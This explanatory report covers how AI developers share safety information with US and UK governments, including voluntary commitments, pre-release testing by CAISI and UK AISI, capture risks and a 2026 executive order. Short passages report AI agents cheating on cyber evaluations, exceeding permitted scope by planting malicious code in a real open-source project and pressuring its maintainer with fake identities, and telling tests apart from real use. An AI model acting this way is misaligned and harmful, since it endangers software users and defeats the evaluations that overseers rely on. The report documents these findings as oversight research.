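# How AI developers communicate with governments, academics and foreign states on safety, and whether it shapes policy

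## Why AI developers and governments talk about safety

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their staff communicate with governments about the safety of those models by giving government testers access to unreleased models, briefing officials in private, reporting incidents, helping to draft codes and lobbying over bills. Governments take part because developers hold most of the knowledge about the newest models. Developers have their own reason to take part, since governments can restrict what they release and sell. It is much harder to establish whether these exchanges change policy, and in whose favour, than to show that they happen.

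AI companies differ in what they want from talking about safety. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the motives that policy experts attribute to the companies: profit, light regulation, stable rules, a good reputation, and the freedom to keep researching and deploying.

The developers' closest technical contacts in government are the testing institutes. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Its staff want good measurements of national-security risks. They have expertise, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the companies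 is legally required to listen to them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also lacks regulatory powers, though Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's.

Security agencies know about adversaries and attacks, and they want a say over sensitive findings. In June 2026 Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, was meanwhile urging officials to preserve CAISI's role.

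Legislators can write binding rules but usually know the least about what those rules would cover. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models in separate classified sessions. *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (Anews, 2026) described the sessions as among the first of their kind. Anthropic was then withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public because it feared people would use it to exploit security flaws. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, wanted help preparing the government to use AI for defence. Another member, August Pfluger, wanted guardrails to protect children after watching a demonstration of models with their safeguards removed.

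Academics bring methods and independence but mostly lack access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few outsiders can rebuild one to check a company's results. Foreign governments have even less access. Their citizens use models trained in another country, and these governments want warning of dangers they had no part in creating. American officials have their own reasons to be cautious about sharing. The April briefings, for example, also touched on a White House memo alleging that China was copying American models on an industrial scale.

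### The information gap

A developer learns a lot about a new model before any customer sees it. Its researchers choose the training data, watch for safety problems during training, run internal tests and then use the model inside the company, sometimes for months. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers often lack information that developers have, including details of the training data, safety problems and test results. They add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they sell.

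Regulators can learn something about a model once it is released, because users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only inside a company gets none of this scrutiny. Regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how employees use them. Officials need that information to know where to look, but only oversight could compel a company to provide it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before and during testing. California's SB 53, a transparency law signed in September 2025, does cover internal use, but it requires summaries of risk rather than the underlying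 test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in it for independent verification.

Late disclosure makes the gap worse. According to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), governments learn about capabilities late, often only when a model goes on sale. The paper recommends that developers share early warning signs as soon as internal tests find them. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists.

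Even if a developer told a government everything it knew about a model, officials would share the developer's uncertainty about what the model can do. Tests before release do not reliably find dangerous capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

### Should the talking start early?

One argument for engaging early is that rules are easier to change before they are drafted, when nobody has defended their wording in public and no coalition depends on a particular clause. A developer who explains at that stage that a proposed test cannot work may save everyone trouble, because a year later the same change would need an amendment and the votes to pass it. Early choices also tend to last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the early internet to argue that initial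 technical and political design decisions set paths that are difficult to leave.

The other argument is that governments need time to prepare. Models improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. An agency that learns of a new hacking capability in the week of release has no time to hire specialists or warn the operators of water systems. *The Closing Window* adds that governments can restrain a dangerous line of development only if they learn of it before the dangerous system is finished.

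The case against starts from the same fact, that early rules are easy to change. If the developer is the only knowledgeable party in the discussion, officials are likely to adopt its account of the problem. If every early briefing is about foreign hackers, for example, officials will tend to write rules about foreign hackers, and the companies' own internal use of their models may never come up. Outside groups also cannot comment on these conversations as they could on a published draft. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on an arrangement open to this objection: the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as ad hoc, and technology companies were pitching ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts.

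Even honest advice can do harm when it comes early, because officials who act on thin evidence may lock in measures that do not work. But if they wait for good evidence, they leave the public exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma".

Much of this dispute conflates disclosing facts early, such as a test result or an incident, with negotiating early over what the rules should be. The objection applies mainly to negotiation. It also applies to disclosure when the company selects the facts and nobody can check them, so the crux seems to be how far officials can verify what they hear. Bommasani and colleagues favour what they call "trust but verify", in which policymakers use industry's expertise and have someone independent test its safety claims. An official with a capable testing staff risks much less by talking to developers early than one without.

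### The 2023 White House commitments

Leading AI companies first made major voluntary commitments to a government in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight public promises that no law enforces. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The second of the eight commitments dealt with communication, and its wording differs between two documents. In the fact sheet, the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the companies commit to sharing information on how to manage AI risks with one another and with governments, civil society and academia. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is weaker, committing the companies to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety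 risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They also promise to join a forum for developing shared standards and to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". Nobody set a deadline, a format or a way of checking, and the commitments were to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

Governments soon set up bodies that could receive such information. The United States and Britain each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025. It still had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources*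 (2026), its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt to find out whether the promised communication took place. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments, and scored all 16 signatories on each. They counted only documents that the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

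The companies scored an average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. The commitment with the lowest average score was to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, a difference explained by whether Palantir scored zero or full marks.

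The four indicators on information sharing varied widely:

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, of 16 |
|---|---|
| It belonged to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| It shared non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum circulated information about risks | 7 |
| It shared non-public information with government | 2 |

The two companies in the last row, OpenAI and Anthropic, had each signed a memorandum that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to its models. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for testifying to Congress, selling AI systems to agencies or answering investigators. All 16 companies had joined the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone passed non-public information to the government through it.

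Except for public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof of what they did, and some may have been unable to disclose what they had told officials. A score of zero therefore means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the company may still have shared information. A score of one is also weak evidence. A company could earn points for sharing with its peers by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and a membership or a memorandum shows that a channel exists but not what was shared through it. The researchers also had no baseline, so they could not tell whether any company acted differently because it had signed. None of the 30 indicators covers sharing risk information with academics, so the study does not measure that half of the promise.

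Reporting by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, cited by Wang and colleagues, offers some support. She asked the seven original signatories directly in 2024, and six replied. She too found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on technical work such as testing and watermarking. The safest reading is that, a year or more after most of them signed, 14 of the 16 companies had given no public evidence of sharing non-public information with the government. Google and Microsoft signed testing agreements in May 2026.

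### Capture, and a test of influence

Critics of close contact between companies and officials often call the result regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts the economist George Stigler's classic version of the idea, that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. The paper also lists fast innovation, an information gap and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and frontier AI has all three. Stigler was thinking of established firms that welcome strict rules to keep out newcomers. Wei and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers companies lobbying for weak rules or none.

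Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. For example, pressure from developers might lead a legislature to exempt the riskiest models from testing. The definition excludes bad laws that no company sought and good laws that companies asked for. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable because it gives officials expertise and a view of the technology that they would otherwise lack.

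Information capture means gaining control over a regulator's decisions by controlling the information it relies on. An agency risks this if it sets its danger threshold using only the test results a developer chose to send. Withholding information is one method, and Wei and colleagues also list overloading officials with material. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and options policymakers consider, as when a committee that has heard only about chatbots and children never schedules a hearing on cyberattacks. Wei and colleagues treat agenda-setting as a form of information capture, and the experts they interviewed named it more often than any other channel.

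Before anyone can argue about capture, someone has to show influence, and companies' requests often coincide with things that officials meant to do anyway. A claim that a developer influenced a decision is convincing when it meets four conditions:

1. A document records what the developer asked for.
2. The developer asked before officials made the decision.
3. The policy then moved towards the request.
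4. Someone has examined the rival explanations, and they account for the change less well.

In a hypothetical example, a state senator proposes a bill in February that would require AI developers to report serious incidents within two days. In March a company called Northlake sends the committee a public letter asking for a ten-day deadline and the removal of a clause that protects whistleblowers. In May the committee adopts a new text that sets a seven-day deadline and keeps the whistleblower clause.

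The letter on file predates the vote, but that is not quite enough to show that it influenced the deadline. The senator's staff may already have settled on seven days in February, so a researcher would want to see the earlier drafts. The bill moved the deadline by five of the eight days Northlake wanted. It made no change on whistleblowers, and an accurate account should report that refusal as well as the success.

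The deadline may have another explanation. In April a neighbouring state passed a law with a seven-day deadline, and the senator told a reporter that she wanted the two laws to match. That would explain why the deadline is exactly seven days, whereas Northlake's letter would explain only why it is longer than two. Northlake may have helped, but this evidence doesn't show that it did. If the May text also defined "serious incident" in a long, peculiar phrase found only in Northlake's letter, the neighbour's law could not explain the wording. That would show that Northlake influenced the definition, but its influence on the deadline would still be unproven.

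Finding a link would show only that Northlake influenced the new definition. To call this capture, a critic would still have to argue that the definition leaves the public worse off. Failing to find a link would not rule out influence, because Northlake could have made its case in a closed briefing, leaving no letter, or persuaded the senator in January to leave a requirement out of the bill, in which case no amendment would record the change.

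## Giving government testers access to models before release

In pre-release testing, a developer gives officials access to a model so they can examine what it does without relying on the company's account. Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that congressional staff heard about in April 2026, is the easiest case to follow because UK AISI tested it and published its results in some detail.

### From agreement to published result

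Developers and governments sign an agreement before testing begins. The first American agreements date from August 29, 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024) describes the memoranda as a framework for access to each company's major new models, before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that such memoranda are not legally binding. UK AISI also works with both companies on a voluntary basis.

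Next the developer supplies a version of the model, and the version determines what testers can learn. Models on public sale have safeguards, such as training that makes them refuse dangerous requests and filters that block those requests. If a tester asks such a model to break into a server and it refuses, the tester learns only that the safeguards worked once. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model is able to do, and so what it could do for someone who stole it or got past the filters. CAISI therefore often receives versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers still need a version with the safeguards in place to find out how well they work.

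CAISI's own staff run the American tests. Evaluators from elsewhere in government can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists from several agencies that CAISI convenes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025 and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* (2025). The UK's AI Security Institute studies similar risks, but also how models behave when nobody is misusing them. In April 2026, for example, it published an update on how it tests whether a model would sabotage AI safety research.

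UK AISI began its cyber testing of Mythos Preview with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

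Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which UK AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to get through before reaching that equipment, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

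UK AISI cautioned that the simulated networks had no defenders and that the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

The testers then report their findings to the developer. In 2024 the American institute planned to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, working closely with its British counterpart. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says UK AISI's results inform daily contact with companies and national-security partners, which it credits with strengthening safeguards in real systems. The companies' own publications partly support this. Transformer found that OpenAI's model card for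 GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable, which describe the models and their risks, both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered. Neither lists any from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but the omission leaves outsiders with no way to judge its work.

Findings about safeguards give engineers something to fix, whereas findings about capabilities mostly matter for deciding who should get the model. UK AISI's post on Mythos Preview mentions no change that Anthropic made in response. Anthropic limited the model to about 50 partners, but it is unclear whether UK AISI's results influenced that decision.

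The last step, publication, is optional. UK AISI's post on Mythos Preview ended with advice for organisations that might be attacked, such as installing security updates and keeping thorough logs. UK AISI also publishes findings about safeguards in general terms. In December 2025 it summed up two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), safeguards were improving, but testers could still find a way round them on every system they had tried.

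### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 memoranda soon led the American and British institutes to test two models together before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes published accounts of the tests in November and December of that year.

Lutnick's reorganisation in June 2025 kept the testing but changed its purpose. He said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and that standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the government, reach voluntary agreements with developers and assess foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. As well as testing American companies' models, the small office was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

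On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It added that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding. The government's two announcements show how the emphasis moved:

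| | August 2024 (NIST) | May 2026 (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, plus renegotiated agreements with earlier partners |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Evaluation before release and assessment afterwards |
| Main subject | Capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | National-security capabilities and risks, and the state of international competition |
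| What developers get | Feedback on possible safety improvements, with British help | Support for "voluntary product improvements" |
| Classified testing | No mention | Supported |

The last row is a real expansion, because in 2025 Lutnick had told CAISI to lead *unclassified* evaluations. Testing in classified settings would let officials build tasks from secret knowledge, for instance of how a foreign intelligence service breaks into networks, but they can publish less of what they find. The table compares press announcements, though, and the agreements may contain terms that neither side announced.

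CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations includes work done both before and after release, and CAISI did not say how many were done before. It named no models and gave no results. The count is evidence of an active testing programme, but it doesn't measure how often officials learned of a danger in time to act.

By May 11 the Commerce Department had taken down the announcement without explanation, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that the White House had told CAISI to remove it while officials finished an executive order. President Trump signed the order on June 2, and it led to the voluntary framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access. The White House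 said on August 3 that the framework was final but did not release the document or the testing metrics, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

### Where testing falls short

A developer can decline to take part, or release a model before the testers have finished. Neither of the American announcements mentions a power to delay a release. An agency that cannot delay a release can still publish its findings, which puts some pressure on a company that ignores a serious warning. In June 2026, however, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments.

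Money is also short, at least in Washington. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funds at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from a loan, and estimated that UK AISI had more than three times the staff. In June, a House committee tried to authorise more money, but a procedural rule limited the bill to $20 million. The shortage affects test results. UK AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes, on each attempt at its simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A tester with less money or time would have stopped earlier and reported weaker performance.

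The developer also decides which version the testers see, and when. The version can affect the results, as UK AISI found when it received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and did not finish Cooling Tower. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap as wide as the one on The Last Ones would still occur about a quarter of the time. But the Cooling Tower results point the same way, and UK AISI judged the newer version stronger. It concluded that capabilities can jump without a new release, so a reassuring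 result on one checkpoint may not hold for the version that customers get.

Testers may also run out of hard enough tests. UK AISI keeps a separate set of narrower hacking tasks and rates each by how long a human expert would need. It then estimates the longest task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours. UK AISI could no longer measure how good the model was, even though it had deliberately limited the model to a small token budget. It is now building test networks with active defences.

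A high score can mislead if the model cheated, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Results can also mislead when testers evaluate agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher interviewed for the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through could miss a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

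In the summer of 2026, UK AISI found that removing safeguards creates its own risks. In a routine cyber test, it had given models internet access and switched off the filters against misuse. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). The institute disclosed the incident itself and has since tightened the security of its tests. A government that asks for models without safeguards has to be able to contain them, which requires engineers as well as evaluators.

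### Who CAISSI answers to

By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed CAISSI and was in a weak position. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff were reporting informally to the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account fits CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which in October relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

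The centre had no permanent head who might have resisted. Chris Fall took over in the spring after the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. Fall resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and Arvind Raman became acting head while still running NIST.

The Associated Press also found that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, though other organisations have published two pieces of work done with it. In July, after the order to stop, UK AISI posted a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks that it had developed through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI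 partnership* (2026). Neither publication is a government assessment of a new American model, the kind Congress began asking about in August.

Critics fear that officials close to the president could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter for the executive to decide in secret, and neglecting risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Supporters think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The Associated Press reported no case of anyone altering a result, but outsiders would struggle to detect one now that publication has halted.

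The White House did not answer the agency's questions about CAISI. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a risk report he had commissioned from his science advisers. A White House official had earlier given The Information a more practical reason for the move, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed a need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. That reason has some merit, since CAISI, as Transformer described it, had been producing technical evaluations that decision-makers barely used. Moving its staff closer might fix that, though it would also make them easier to pressure.

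The companies have mostly asked for a stronger centre. In early June 2026 OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the unit's ability to run sophisticated tests. A developer may want a better-funded examiner because it values competent testing. It may also prefer to work with a familiar examiner that can't block a release, rather than deal with security officials who might try to block one. The available evidence doesn't show which motive matters more, but it shows that OpenAI had little success. Five months after the blueprint, Congress was still giving the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of the Associated Press's figure for UK AISI's budget. The centre had also lost its director and moved closer to the White House.

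The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have promoted independent evaluation firms. The companies can limit what those firms see and can stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role was left for government testing if developers were also encouraged to arrange their own evaluations. In September Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

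### Testing through the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department put the testing relationship under about as much political strain as a voluntary arrangement is likely to face. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A senior Pentagon official said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business impact than feared*). Amodei answered that he could not accept the terms "in good conscience".

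On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes the rulings that followed. On March 26, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the two legal designations behind the label. In August, the same judge permanently struck down that designation. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, so the Pentagon may still keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems.

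Testing went on throughout the spring. In mid-April, Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed a Politico report that CAISI was actively testing how well Mythos could hack, though Reuters could not immediately confirm it. A few days later, two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was also using Mythos Preview. In May, a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic's agreement was still running, with an updated memorandum. The spokesperson's statement is the firmest evidence of the three, since the April reports rest on unnamed sources or on another outlet's work.

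The testing arrangement survived, but it was under less strain than the headlines suggest. The judge had already blocked Trump's order when Politico described officials as sidestepping it, so CAISI was probably not defying any ban in force in April. CAISI's agreement also ran through the Commerce Department, while the dispute was with the Pentagon over how soldiers and spies could use a model they had bought. CAISI was testing what the model could do, which neither side had any reason to dispute. The government also wanted to understand an unusually capable hacking tool, and the company, which was suing the government, could point to the testing as proof of good faith. A dispute over the tests themselves, such as a demand to see training data or delay a launch, might have ended differently.

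The dispute didn't deter other developers either. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced their agreements with CAISI while Anthropic was in court. They may have thought the dispute was irrelevant to testing, or they may have seen what happened to Anthropic and decided that cooperating was safer.

The channel gave Anthropic little protection in June. On June 9 the company released Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists, in what it called a collaboration with the US government, and released Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched them off for every customer until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

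CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer concluded that the decision came from a struggle among people with access to the president, and that the evaluations had little influence on it. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but it was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

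## Private access to the White House: the 2026 executive order

On May 21, 2026, three weeks before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump called off the signing of a broader executive order on AI about three hours before the ceremony. He did so after a private phone call from his former AI adviser, David Sacks. Trump signed a slightly different version on June 2. The May draft leaked, so anyone can compare the two texts. Private lobbying seldom leaves such good evidence of what changed, but the evidence about who told Trump what is much weaker.

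### The Mythos briefings

In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, use the model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that some of the flaws the model had found had survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests.

Anthropic briefed senior government officials on the model's full capabilities, for attack as well as defence, before releasing it to anyone outside the company, according to an Anthropic official quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that the briefings included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then confirmed publicly that the company had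 briefed the administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). The evidence that the briefings came before the release is the company's own account.

On April 21, Axios reported that CISA still had no access to Mythos Preview, although some other agencies did. CISA would have to warn power companies about the model, so it had to rely on what others told it.

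Senior officials still took the warning seriously. On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting to make sure banks were preparing their defences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Ten days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, was due to meet Amodei, whose company was then suing the administration.

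The White House also began to control who could use the model, without any published rule. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cited press reports that it had blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, and described this as a kind of ad hoc licensing. Officials did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable according to tests by OpenAI and UK AISI. Anthropic had raised the alarm and faced tighter restrictions, which could discourage developers from being candid with officials. However, candour may not have been the reason for the restrictions, since Mythos was also the stronger model and came first.

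### The May draft

Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order in response. The Daily Beast described a flurry of private, high-level meetings with executives from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Commerce wanted CAISI to keep leading the testing of models, while the intelligence agencies wanted to lead it themselves. In May, Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

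The leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, was much milder than Hassett's idea. Most of it told agencies to strengthen their own computer systems. The part about new models gave several agencies 60 days to set up a procedure with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
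2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building passes that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 90 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access to secure critical infrastructure.

All of this was voluntary. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

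The draft counted the 90 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although most news reports described them as a period before public release. For a model like Mythos Preview, which went to partners in April and was still closed to the public in late May, the government would have needed access in the winter.

Companies learned the details before the public did. The White House began sharing them with industry officials on the evening of Tuesday, May 19, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reported that industry officials pushed to cut the 90 days to 14. One source said the officials also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews.

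That week, outside the industry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives signed an open letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. They wanted mandatory testing, which the draft ruled out.

### The cancelled signing

Sacks, a venture capitalist, had left his post as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March but kept his access. Three officials who had worked on the order briefed him that week: science adviser Michael Kratsios, staff secretary Will Scharf and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. He told them he could accept it but pushed for a shorter window, according to a Washington Post story reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026). On Wednesday night he began to raise objections. On Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling even his staff and, according to a White House official quoted by Cai and colleagues,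 "derailed" the order.

Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, and that government reviews would slow them down and help China catch up. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice, that it would delay small updates to existing models, and that a later administration might abuse it. Officials who had drafted the order replied that 90 days was a maximum, that the order would not delay minor updates, and that it could not bind a future president. The last reply did not address Sacks's worry about a later president who wanted stricter rules, because such a president could make an existing review system compulsory more easily than set up a new one.

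That morning, Trump told reporters he had postponed the signing because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said.

The developers were split. OpenAI supported the outline of the order, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had spoken publicly the week before in favour of working with the government on safe deployment. Kahn reported that Anthropic had also indicated support. On June 2, Anthropic publicly called the signed order "an important step".

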